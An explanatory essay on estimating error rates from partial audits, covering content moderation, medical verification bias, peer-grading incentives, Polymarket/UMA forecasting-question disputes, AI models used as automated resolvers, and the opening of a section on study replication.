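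Assigning cases at random can recover some of the missing information. If the site hands out posts at random, Leon's 88 correct flags suggest that at least about 88 posts per 1,000 are false. Kira caught 38, so she probably missed 50 or more. This comparison takes no extra work, but it gives only a lower limit on how many false posts Kira missed and no information about what Leon missed.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use a related idea, which they call contraction, to compare an algorithm with bail judges. They start with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. The algorithm then "detains" the riskiest of these until it has released as few people as a stricter judge did. The researchers can then compare the outcomes of the people each released.

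In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied similar reasoning to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City. Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day. Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges did, which reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing the same number of defendants, starting with those at highest predicted risk, would have reduced missed court dates by 32.9%.

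This comparison only required jailing people who had been released. Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated that using the algorithm for every decision could cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people. That estimate is less secure because they had to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They assumed these defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, but judges may have seen warning signs that nobody recorded. The researchers found similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about such signs.

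### Auditing the unflagged posts

A random audit lets the site estimate how many false posts each moderator missed instead of guessing. Suppose the site also checks a random tenth of the posts that each moderator left alone, which is 96 of Kira's 960 and 89 of Leon's 890. Each false post the auditors find stands for ten. If they find six among Kira's posts and one among Leon's, the site estimates that Kira missed 60 and Leon 10. Kira caught 38 false posts and Leon caught 88, so Kira's estimated share of false posts caught is 38/(38 + 60) = 39%, and Leon's is 88/(88 + 10) = 90%.

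This is inverse-probability weighting. In general, if yᵢ is 1 for a false post and 0 for a true one, and πᵢ is the probability that the site checks post i, the estimated number of false posts is

Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the checked posts.

Each post adds yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds yᵢ. Here πᵢ is 1 for flagged posts and 0.1 for the rest. The probabilities can differ between posts, but the site must know them, and none can be zero.

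Begg and Greenes proposed an equivalent correction for medical tests in 1983. It takes the rate of disease among checked patients with a given test result and applies it to the unchecked patients with the same result. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

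- Of 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Scaling up gives about 67 cancers.
- Of 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. Scaling up gives 50.

Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The corrected figure is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, whether a patient is checked is unrelated to whether they have the disease. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a version that also groups patients by other recorded information, such as imaging, but no version can adjust for reasons that nobody recorded. Suppose the site checks Kira's unflagged posts only when readers complain, and readers complain about half of the false ones and a tenth of the true ones. The site then checks 121 posts and finds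 31 false. Applying that rate to all 960 unflagged posts gives an estimate of 246 missed posts, about four times the real number. A random audit meets the assumption because a random draw doesn't depend on whether a post is false.

### When errors are rare

The estimates from a 10% audit are very rough. The standard error is about 23 posts for Kira, who missed 62, and 10 for Leon, who missed 12. Even so, Leon's estimated share of false posts caught is correctly higher than Kira's in more than 99% of such audits. But if another moderator had missed 24 posts, twice as many as Leon, the auditors would find more misses by that moderator than by Leon only about 65% of the time.

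The estimate for Leon depends on one or two posts. If the auditors find none, one, two or three false posts among his 89, the estimated share of false posts he catches is 100%, 90%, 81% or 75%. They find none in 28% of audits, which makes him appear to catch every false post. He could still have missed as many as 28 at the usual 95% level, so the site should report that he probably catches more than three quarters of false posts.

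Medical studies have the same difficulty. In the example by Cronin and Vickers, the corrected detection rate would have been 100% if the biopsies had found no missed cancers, 87% with one and 77% with two. They also cite a published study of a cervical cancer test in 435 women that found no missed cases and reported a corrected rate of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced that rate to 70%.

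Confidence intervals don't fully solve this. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies with 5,000 patients, 10% of whom were checked, and estimated how well the test separated sick from healthy people. Their 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. In another simulation, they checked 60% of patients but hardly any with low test results, so they found almost no missed cases. The intervals then contained the true value 67% of the time. The reliability of the intervals depends on how many missed cases the auditors find, and the overall checking rate is a poor guide to that number.

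Pooling audits over time makes estimates more precise. If Leon's performance stays the same, the standard error of Leon's estimate falls from 86% of the true number after one batch to 27% after ten.

### Adding a cheap label

The site can also have an AI classifier label every post. Suppose it marks 90% of false posts as false, along with 1% of true ones. Among Leon's 890 unflagged posts, it marks 20 as false. Only 11 of those are actually false, and it misses one other false post. If the site relied on the classifier alone, it would conclude that Leon missed 20 false posts instead of 12.

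A small audit can correct this bias. Let f be the classifier's label and y the auditor's, both coded 1 for false. With N unflagged posts and n audited ones, the estimated share of false posts is

(average of f over all N posts) + (average of y − f over the n audited posts).

The second term estimates how far the classifier's average is from the truth. If the auditors disagree with the classifier on just one of Leon's 89 audited posts, a true post that it marked as false, the full estimate is 20/890 − 1/89 = 10/890, or ten missed posts. Over many random audits, the full estimate averages 12 missed posts, the correct number, however biased the classifier is.

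In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this approach for scientists who have many machine predictions but few careful measurements. They extended it from averages to medians and regression coefficients. For averages, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. The classifier must not have learned from the audited posts, because it would then look more accurate on them than on the others.

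Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% interval for a large pool of cases as the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²(f − y)/n + σ²(f)/N),

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. With the audit alone, the square root contains only σ²(y)/n. When N is large, the classifier therefore helps if f − y varies less than y does. For a rare error, this roughly means that the classifier must make fewer mistakes than there are errors to find. Leon missed 12 posts out of 890, so a classifier with 98% accuracy, which makes about 18 mistakes, would give a worse estimate than ignoring it.

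Later versions multiply f by a weight λ in both terms. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and that with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as an estimate from the audit alone. The saving then disappears only when the classifier's labels are uncorrelated with the truth. The best weight is about 0.85 for Kira's posts and 0.55 for Leon's.

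A site can also use the classifier to decide which posts to audit. For example, it could check all 20 of Leon's marked posts and a random 69 of the other 870, giving each of the latter a weight of 870/69. This takes the same 89 checks as before. The standard errors for the number of missed posts are:

| Method | Kira (62 missed) | Leon (12 missed) |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit alone | 23 | 10 |
| Audit and classifier, λ = 1 | 12 | 9.5 |
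| Audit and classifier, best λ | 11 | 7.3 |
| All marked posts, others at random | 13 | 3.4 |

For Kira, any use of the classifier roughly halves the error. For Leon, giving the classifier full weight hardly helps, while targeted checking cuts the error by two thirds. The best λ is also hard to find from his audit. If the auditors find no false posts, the λ calculated from the audit is zero, and the estimate is again that he missed no false posts. The site would do better to set λ from earlier audits.

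### Why paying for agreement can fail

Audits also affect how carefully people work. Moderators who know that nobody will check most of their decisions may stop reading the posts. One response is to pay them for agreeing with one another, as peer prediction does. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows why this can backfire when moderators have an easier way to agree than reading the posts.

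Suppose half the posts in a queue are false. A moderator who reads carefully is right 90% of the time, and the effort costs her 10 cents. She gets $1 if she agrees with a colleague. If both read carefully, they agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so each earns 72 cents on average after effort. But if everyone flags posts that lack a link, and having a link is unrelated to being true, they always agree and earn the full dollar. A lone careful reader would then agree with the others half the time and earn 40 cents on average after effort.

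Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every payment scheme that uses only the judges' reports and needs no prior knowledge of how judges' information is distributed. Such a scheme can't distinguish careful judgements from reports of a low-effort signal. If careful work takes effort, every such scheme has situations in which all the judges would be better off using the low-effort signal.

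The alternative is to check some posts and pay a fixed amount for the rest. With probability p, a trusted auditor judges the post, and the moderator gets $1 for agreeing with the auditor. Careful reading pays if

0.9p − 0.10 ≥ 0.5p,

so the site has to check at least 25% of posts. In general, the minimum is the cost of effort divided by the extra reward that careful work earns when there is a check. Doubling the reward at stake in each check therefore halves the required rate. Careful reading is then the best choice whatever the other moderators do.

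Paying for agreement on the unchecked posts means the site has to check more posts, because the payment rewards looking for links. For everyone to earn more by reading than by looking for links, the site has to check at least 48% of posts. To persuade one moderator to start reading while the others look for links, it has to check 67%.

Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, adding any of the peer prediction schemes they examined doesn't reduce the number of checks needed to make honest work the best outcome for the group. They assume that payments cost the organiser nothing, which is reasonable for grades or reputation points but less so for wages. They also assume that careful work is worth the effort when a check is certain.

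It is less clear how often people coordinate on a shortcut. In some experiments people reported truthfully, but in another they colluded. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), a summary of the later journal article, concedes that a large class might not settle on one superficial feature of an essay, but suggests that students who combined several would reach similar grades. If coordination is unlikely, paying for agreement may encourage some effort where no checks are possible. Where checks are possible, the result supports Lehmann's advice against such payments.

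### Spot checks in a university course

Students in a course on computers and society at the University of British Columbia grade one another's weekly essays. Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown (2015), in *Mechanical TA*, describe the first version of the system, for a class of about 70. Teaching assistants marked every review by a new grader until the student had shown they could grade well. After that, students got full marks for their reviews unless an assistant checked them. This is close to the fixed payment that Gao and colleagues recommend.

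The assistants checked a random sample of essays and every essay graded 80% or higher, because students might otherwise avoid work by giving everyone high grades. Reviews by the approved graders were clearly better than those by students still under supervision. But the records did not distinguish reviews chosen at random from those that students had appealed, so inverse-probability weighting was impossible. Wright and colleagues argue that appeals would mostly bring in bad reviews by approved graders, so this bias can't explain the difference.

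*Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) reports on four later course offerings, with 118 to 194 students and 11 assignments each. Most essays received grades from four or five classmates, and three to five assistants checked between 474 and 934 essays per offering. Even 474 checks would cover more than a fifth of the essays in the largest class, so "occasional" checks can still be a lot of work.

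The estimated reliability of student graders rose by up to 36% during a term. Students' average rating of the fairness of their grades rose from 2.7 to 3.25 out of 5 after the system began weighting graders by estimated reliability. These results are encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the reliability figures come from the system's own statistical model, which relies partly on agreement between students.

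Most of the checks went to essays with suspiciously high grades or large disagreements. This is a sensible way to find bad grading, but the checked essays can't show how good the average grade is unless the system records each essay's chance of selection. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, by Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, describes a scheme that sets the probability of a check according to the grade a student reports. It gives the same incentives as checking at a fixed rate, with less checking. Because the probabilities are set in advance, a site could also use them to weight the checked essays and estimate how good the average grade is.

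### When auditors make mistakes

The examples so far assume that auditors are always right. When errors are rare, even a very good auditor can distort the results. Suppose an auditor recognises every false post but wrongly calls 2% of true posts false. Among Leon's 890 unflagged posts, the audit would count about 18 true posts as misses, in addition to the 12 real ones, and his estimated share of false posts caught would fall from 88% to 75%. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* warns of the same effect in medicine, where researchers may compare a new malaria test with the verdict of a microscopist whose accuracy nobody has measured.

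If the site knows the auditor's error rates, it can correct for the expected mistakes as it would for other noisy labels. If it doesn't, it can have a second auditor check the same posts and compare the two auditors' answers. Suppose a batch contains 100 false posts and neither auditor ever calls a true post false. Each finds 70 of the false posts, and they miss posts independently, so 49 appear on both lists. The second auditor found 49 of the first one's 70, or 70%, which suggests that she finds 70% of all false posts. Dividing the 70 she found by 0.7 gives an estimate of 100 false posts, which matches the true total.

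Now suppose that 20 of the false posts are so convincing that both auditors always miss them, and that each independently misses an eighth of the other 80. Each still finds 70, but about 61 are now on both lists. By the same reasoning, each auditor appears to find 87.5% of false posts, although the true figure is 70%. The estimated total is 80, which leaves out the 20 convincing posts.

When auditors can also call true posts false, there are more unknowns. Two auditors and one group of posts give three independent frequencies, for five unknowns: two error rates for each auditor and the share of false posts. Hui and Walter showed that a second group with a different share of false posts can close the gap, because it adds three frequencies and only one unknown. In general, with R auditors and S groups, there are enough frequencies if

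S ≥ R/(2^(R−1) − 1),

as *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* explains. Two auditors therefore need two groups, while three auditors need only one.

Hui and Walter's method requires two groups with different shares of false posts, and each auditor's error rates must be the same in both. Flagged and unflagged posts meet the first requirement, because far more of the flagged ones are false, but they may not meet the second. An auditor who can see the flag may be quicker to call the post false. Hiding the flags would remove that influence, but the error rates would still differ if moderators tend to miss the posts that are also hardest for auditors.

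The auditors' mistakes must also be independent given the truth, as in the Dawid–Skene model. They probably aren't if the auditors follow the same guidelines or search the same websites. With two auditors and two groups, the six frequencies are just enough to estimate the six unknowns and can't also test for shared mistakes. The site therefore has to judge from how the auditors work whether the same posts are likely to fool them.

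## Who declares the outcome of a forecasting question

A forecasting site needs somebody to read each question's rule, look at the evidence and declare an official result. Every forecaster who answered is scored against that result, so one mistake changes all their scores. The best public records of this process come from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy shares that pay a dollar if an event happens. It settles its questions on a public blockchain, so anyone can see who proposed an answer, who disputed it and when.

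### From the written rule to the official result

Every Polymarket question has a short title and a longer written rule, which gives the end date, the sources to consult and the treatment of special cases. The rule takes precedence over the title. Polymarket leaves the decision to UMA, a separate system whose users hold a tradable token and vote on disputed answers. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the path that questions follow:

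1. Polymarket's software sends UMA a request for the answer, usually as soon as the question is set up.
2. When somebody thinks the outcome is known, they propose an answer and put up a bond, a deposit that they stand to lose. The answer can be Yes, No or an even split.
3. Other people then have a limited time to dispute it, between two hours and two days according to Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. If nobody does, the proposed answer becomes the official result.
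4. A first dispute normally resets the question. The software sends a new request, and somebody proposes an answer again.
5. If somebody disputes that answer too, UMA's token holders vote, which takes two to four days. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of theirs.

The penalty in the last step is meant to make voters careful, but it rewards them for agreeing with one another. Like the moderators who all flagged posts without links, a voter does best by guessing what the others will choose.

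Few questions get that far. The published dispute rates differ by a factor of five because they count different things:

| Source | Records up to | Disputed | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nechepurenko | 30 November 2025 | 1,604 disputes | 159,447 proposals | 1.0% |
| Wen and colleagues | 27 October 2025 | 558 markets | 140,582 markets | 0.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 1 September 2026 | 4,334 disputes | 2,123,464 proposals | 0.2% |

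*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) takes its figures from Polymarket's public data feed. Its denominator includes markets that were still open and had no proposed answer. The feed probably also misses many disputes. Nearly three times as many appear on the blockchain only a month later, and repeated disputes over the same question explain little of the gap. Nechepurenko could match only 56% of the questions on the blockchain to records in the feed.

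In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted blockchain events as Nechepurenko did, but nine months later and across more of Polymarket's contracts. They found 13 times as many proposals but less than three times as many disputes, so the dispute rate was lower. It had probably begun to fall earlier, since in Nechepurenko's data people disputed 2.6% of proposals under one older version of the software and 0.3% under the newest. Neither paper establishes the reason, which could be easier questions, better proposers or less scrutiny.

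A dispute makes another one much more likely. People disputed 253 of the 1,477 requests that followed a reset, or 17%. This suggests most first disputes concern a mistake or premature answer that a second proposal can fix, while a minority reflect real disagreement about the question.

The dispute rate doesn't measure how often answers are wrong, because a wrong answer becomes official if nobody challenges it, and some people challenge right answers. In November 2025, the first proposal in the newest version matched the final result 99.9% of the time, but this doesn't measure accuracy either, because an undisputed proposal automatically becomes the final result.

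Checking official results against an outside source gives better evidence of whether they are right. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, dated 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes, by the first qualifying web report. In 98% of the related markets, those dates implied the same result as Polymarket's. This figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because they chose events that a single report could settle and had already dropped some whose dates conflicted with the market. Even so, it suggests that official results are usually right when the question is plain.

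### Rules that change while the question is open

Polymarket can publish a clarification when a rule turns out to be unclear, but its policy is that a clarification should not change a question's basic intent. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators, affecting 1,350 of 185,550 questions. A reset question has more than one request, so some clarifications apply to several requests, giving 1,711 pairs of a clarification and a request. In 1,426 of these pairs (83%), the clarification came after the request but before the first proposed answer. In another 99, it came after a reset and before the next proposal.

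The request usually exists from the start, so most clarifications arrive while people are still forecasting. This is better than clarifying a rule after somebody has proposed an answer, when the adjudicator may already know who will gain. But it means that forecasts made before and after a clarification can be answers to different questions.

Suppose a question asks whether a company will "launch" a product this year. A forecaster expects a limited trial and says 80%. In October a clarification excludes trials, and she lowers her forecast to 20%. If the answer is No, her first forecast has a Brier score of 0.64, although it may have been excellent under the original wording. A site that averages scores over time will penalize her for the months before October. It can avoid this by storing the version of the rule that applied to each forecast and starting a new scoring period whenever a clarification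 changes which events count.

### Three disputed results

The disputes that drew the most attention turned on quite different problems, and more evidence would have helped with only some of them.

In 2025 a Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Traders who had bet on Yes called this a suit, while others said it lacked traditional features such as a tie or a matching jacket and trousers. According to Wen and colleagues, people proposed and disputed both answers before holders of UMA's token voted No. The market had attracted over $200 million in trading. Losing traders complained that the judgement was subjective and that voting power was concentrated. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected accusations of manipulation.

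Both sides had seen the same photographs but disagreed about the meaning of "suit". Without an agreed definition, the target outcome was undefined and the vote could not be right or wrong about it, so an error rate for the label has no clear meaning here.

The question of whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June 2026 had a definition. Under the rule quoted in The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), an agreement had to state that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them. A temporary ceasefire did not count, as 杨 explains in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*.

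The two governments announced an agreement just before the deadline. Supporters of Yes cited President Trump's statement that the deal was complete, Iran's confirmation of it, and the Pakistani prime minister's description of an immediate and permanent end to military operations. Supporters of No pointed out that the memorandum provided for 60 days of further talks and left sanctions and Iran's nuclear programme unsettled. They also argued that the formal signing came on 17 June, two days after the deadline. On that day Trump told reporters he would resume bombing if he didn't like the result.

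The token holders voted Yes. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* later cited continuing attacks as clear proof that the war had not ended. That is weak evidence about the label, because countries can sign a permanent agreement and break it. A better objection is that a memorandum that schedules talks on a final agreement doesn't sound final. But two governments can end a war permanently and still have other matters to negotiate. Careful readers could disagree about the outcome, though the definition narrowed the dispute to the terms of the agreement.

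Critics also objected to how the vote worked. According to a losing trader's analysis reported by CTech, an Israeli business site, seven holders had 50.3% of the voting power and all voted Yes. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026) adds that at least three of the digital wallets that voted Yes had also bet on Yes, which UMA's rules allow.

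This conflict of interest is a serious flaw in the design, but it's less clear that the conflict decided the result. Someone who sincerely believes the answer is Yes would both bet and vote that way. While voting was still open, The Block put the Yes share above 99% of voting power. If the final share was similar, Yes would still have won about 98% of the vote with the seven largest holders excluded. But smaller holders may have followed the large ones to avoid the penalty for losing, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

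The third dispute was over whether Strategy, a company known for its large holdings of bitcoin, would sell any before 31 May 2026. The token holders voted No. Traders objected that the company had sold some in time, as shown in a filing with the US financial regulator that appeared only after the deadline.

If the question was whether Strategy sold bitcoin, the No label is wrong, because a sale later came to light. Under that label, a forecaster who had worked out that a sale was likely and said 90% would have a Brier score of 0.81, against 0.01 for one who said 10%. A No is defensible if the question required public evidence by the deadline, since a market can't wait indefinitely for a possible disclosure. But the outcome then depends on when the company disclosed the sale as well as whether it sold. A separate, later deadline for evidence would have avoided the problem, though the question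 would have taken longer to resolve.

### Central adjudicators and annulled questions

Other sites, such as Kalshi and Metaculus, decide results themselves. According to Kota, Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, has a team that checks outcomes against sources named in advance, and a committee that handles unclear cases. A central adjudicator can build up consistent precedents, and users know whom to hold responsible. But they have to trust one organisation, whereas Polymarket's users have to trust whoever holds the most tokens. Dispute rates can't show which method makes fewer mistakes, because that comparison would require giving both the same questions.

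An adjudicator can also annul a question, which removes it from everyone's scores. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. For a question like the one about Zelenskyy's suit, annulment seems better than choosing a side. It is also better for scoring than treating Polymarket's even split as an outcome of one half. With an outcome of one half, someone who said 50% would get a perfect Brier score of 0 and someone who said 90% would get 0.16, though neither had predicted anything correctly.

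But annulment is another way of selecting which labels exist, and it can distort forecasts. Suppose the event has probability p, and the adjudicator annuls a share a1 of the cases that would have been Yes and a share a0 of those that would have been No. A forecaster's score counts only if the question survives, so under a strictly proper score her best report is

p(1 − a1) / [p(1 − a1) + (1 − p)(1 − a0)].

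If a1 and a0 are equal, the best report is p, so the forecaster still does best by reporting honestly. But in borderline cases, something close to a Yes has often happened. A question about a peace deal is easy to settle if nothing happens and hard if the two sides sign something vague. The forecaster should then report the chance of a Yes among questions that are not thrown out, which is lower than the chance of the event. With p = 50%, a1 = 50% and a0 = 0, the best report is 33%.

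Annulling questions also changes forecasters' average scores. If a forecaster's Brier score averages 0.15 on 92 questions and would have averaged 0.40 on eight others that were annulled, her recorded average is 0.15 instead of 0.17. This can improve her rank if she had made confident mistakes on those eight and others hadn't, but not if everyone else would have done equally badly. Anyone heading for a bad score therefore has a reason to argue that the question was flawed. To limit this, the people who decide on annulments should not see the forecasts, and the site should publish the number of annulments by topic.

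A low annulment rate is not necessarily a good sign either, because an adjudicator can keep it low by declaring answers to questions that have none. Automated systems seem prone to this.

### Automated resolvers

In January 2026 Bosse and colleagues used AI agents with web access to settle 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro researched each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion on the 131 questions where the agents disagreed. An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen results by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each.

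The expert found four errors. One Yes should have been No, one No should have been Yes, and two questions should have been annulled. The estimated error rate of 4.9% comes from these four errors in 100 questions and a flat prior, as in Jøsang and Ismail's formula, which gives (4 + 1)/(100 + 2). The 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. Among the 97 questions that had a proper answer, two results were wrong.

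The system was weaker at annulling questions. The expert thought that three of the 100 questions should have been annulled, all because the required data were unavailable. At that rate, about 45 of the 1,499 should have been annulled, but the system annulled only five. All five annulments came from the second model. The three Gemini agents would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the rule allowed the source.

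The agents also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. If a search finds no report of an American attack on Greenland, there was none. But if it finds no report that the US Treasury added five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list, somebody has to check the list itself, and the Gemini agents got this question wrong. Such mistakes would mostly turn a true Yes into a No, so the two error rates, e1 and e0, may well differ. The sample contains only two wrong answers, one in each direction, which is far too few to show a difference.

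When the same model forecasts and resolves a question, it may make the same mistake in both roles and get a better score for it. Bosse and colleagues used these labels to compare AI forecasters, and Gemini 3 Pro came first with a Brier score of 0.134, ahead of GPT-5 with 0.149. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong, and on those questions Gemini's forecasts are 20 percentage points closer to the wrong answer than GPT-5's because Gemini and the resolver make the same mistakes. The wrong labels would then account for 2 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.008 of Gemini's lead, or about half. There is no evidence that this happened, but a benchmark can easily rule it out by using a resolver unrelated to the forecasters it ranks.

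Wen and colleagues tested language models on a harder set of questions, 259 disputed Polymarket questions that later reached a final result. Each model answered each question three times, and the majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the official result on 232 questions, or 89.58%. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed almost as often, while two versions of GPT-4o agreed on 78% and 71%.

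This measures agreement with an adjudicator, which is different from accuracy. A model that found Strategy's filing and answered Yes would be marked wrong even though it was right about the sale. Suppose the official results were wrong on 26 of the 259 questions. With the same agreement rate, DeepSeek could have been right 99.6% of the time, if 26 of its 27 disagreements fell on those questions, or only 80% of the time, if it agreed with all 26 mistakes.

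The true figure could also be lower than the test suggests, because the researchers only told the models to ignore anything published after the vote, and a model that found a news story about the result could have copied the answer. Still, the test shows that a model can often produce the same result as a slow and expensive vote. To learn whether the model or the vote is more accurate, somebody would have to give the disputed questions to independent readers who didn't know the official result.

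Combining several models helped only slightly when Kota tested three smaller ones on 1,189 Kalshi questions, again using the official results as the truth. All three received the same search results. A vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. Three resolvers that were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes would reach about 90% by majority vote, but these models often made the same mistakes, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.69.

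Letting the models debate made them worse, at about 76%. Kota's explanation is that confident models talked others out of correct answers.

The models' agreement was still useful for deciding which questions needed a person. All three gave the same answer with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. On the remaining 53%, the weighted vote must have been right only about 71% of the time. A site could settle the first group automatically and send the rest to people. Scoring forecasters on the first group alone would be a mistake, because those questions are probably the easiest to forecast as well as to settle.

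Accuracy also varied widely by topic, from above 92% for sports and finance to below 67% for cryptocurrencies and companies. If a site used such a resolver without human help, equally good forecasters in different fields would get quite different scores. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes, but better search won't settle disputes over a question's wording, such as what counts as a suit.

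### Forecasting the adjudicator

When a question is unclear, a forecaster has to predict both the event and how the adjudicator will rule on it. Suppose Mona and Nils each think there is a 60% chance that two countries will announce a vague peace agreement by the deadline, and that nothing else could produce a Yes. Mona thinks there is a 90% chance that the adjudicator would count such an agreement as a Yes, so her best forecast is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. Nils thinks that chance is 20%, so his best forecast is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%.

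| Forecaster | Brier score if the result is Yes | Brier score if the result is No |
|---|---|---|
| Mona (54%) | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Nils (12%) | 0.77 | 0.01 |

They agreed about diplomacy, so the whole difference comes from their opinions about the adjudicator. On a clear question, they might put the chance of acceptance at 99% and 97%. Their forecasts would then be 59.4% and 58.2%, and after a Yes their scores would differ by only 0.01.

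This matters little in a typical long record. If one question in 100 is like the peace deal, the gap of 0.56 between Mona and Nils changes the difference between their averages by less than 0.006, well below the 0.02 that MacKay treats as weak evidence over 100 questions. But people who specialise in diplomacy or politics may face many such questions, and the effect need not average out. Somebody who spends time in the online chat rooms where UMA's voters debate could predict the voters' decisions year after year and build up a record that looks like insight into world affairs.

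Predicting the official result is a legitimate skill for a trader, since the payout depends on it. It is much less useful to a government that wants to know whether a war will end. The market price has the same limitation, because trading continues during a dispute and the price then is largely a forecast of the vote.

Disputed questions could be given less weight if they could be identified in advance. Wen and colleagues asked four language models to identify them from the rule text, using equal numbers of disputed and undisputed questions. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports, and that wording matters less, but the result may also reflect the limits of those models. Either way, the peace deal suggests why disputes are hard to predict, since "permanent" seems clear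 until someone signs a memorandum that may or may not be permanent.

### Treating the written rule as the target

A site can depend less on the adjudicator by treating the correct application of the written rule as the target outcome and the official result as a proxy for it. Forecasters can read the rule in advance, but they can only guess at the voters' habits or financial interests. Treating the official result as a proxy also allows for the adjudicator to make mistakes, whereas the adjudicator's error rate would be zero by definition if the official result were the target.

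The site can then audit its results by asking people with no stake in the question to apply the rule without knowing the official result. With 10,000 results and 100 disputes, for example, they could check all 100 disputed questions and a random 200 of the others, counting each of those 200 as 49.5 questions. The site could use these checks to estimate e1 and e0 for the surrogate correction, separately for disputed and undisputed questions, and to see whether mistakes tend to favour particular forecasters.

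The approach works best for questions like the one about British growth, where the rule names a number and a publication. On the suit question, independent readers might split about evenly, so any majority would be just another vote. The site should annul such a question instead of counting the official result as an error. On the peace deal question, most readers might agree, but this would show only that one reading is more natural.

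A clear rule can also measure the wrong thing. If the question about Strategy did require public evidence by the deadline, No was the correct answer, but it is a poor guide to who understood the company. Auditors who apply the rule faithfully will reproduce this problem, so the site can only solve it by writing a better rule before anyone forecasts.

Finally, forecasters respond to what they are rewarded for. If money or points depend on the official result, Nils is right to say 12%, even if he thinks a fair reading of the rule would give Yes. Scoring his old forecasts against an audited result would penalize him for correctly answering the question the site rewarded him for answering. A site that wants to base credibility estimates on the rule therefore has to announce this in advance and also base its rewards on the audited result.

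## Repeating studies as a test of papers and of those who judged them

Unlike a forecasting question, a claim in a scientific paper usually comes with no written rule or deadline for settling it. Anyone who wants to rate authors, reviewers or forecasters on whether published claims are true therefore needs another source of labels. The obvious source is repeating the study, a phrase researchers use for several different checks.

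Suppose a paper reports that, among 200 students, those who walked to an exam scored higher than those who took the bus. A colleague could repeat the same analysis on the same data. This tests reproducibility, and it would catch a typing error or a wrong number in a table. She could also analyse the data in another reasonable way, for example by adjusting for the students' earlier grades. This tests robustness, or how far the result depends on the choices made in the original analysis. Or she could study 200 new students, which tests replicability. Only this last check can show that the original result was a fluke, because the other two reuse a sample that may have been unusual by chance. If keener students are more likely to walk, the result could pass all three checks even though walking doesn't improve marks.

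The SCORE project (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, applied all three checks on a large scale. It began in 2019, involved 865 researchers and published its main results in April 2026, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The center, a nonprofit that coordinated much of the work, drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from economics to psychology.

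### The same analysis of the same data

For the reproducibility check, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) started with a random sample of 600 papers. Data were available for only 144 (24%). For another 38, the researchers obtained the underlying sources and could try to rebuild the dataset.

They tested 143 of these 182 papers. A claim counted as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched the published one, and as approximately reproduced if every statistic was within 15% of the published value, or within 0.05 for p-values. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong by chance if there were no effect.) Of the tested papers, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately.

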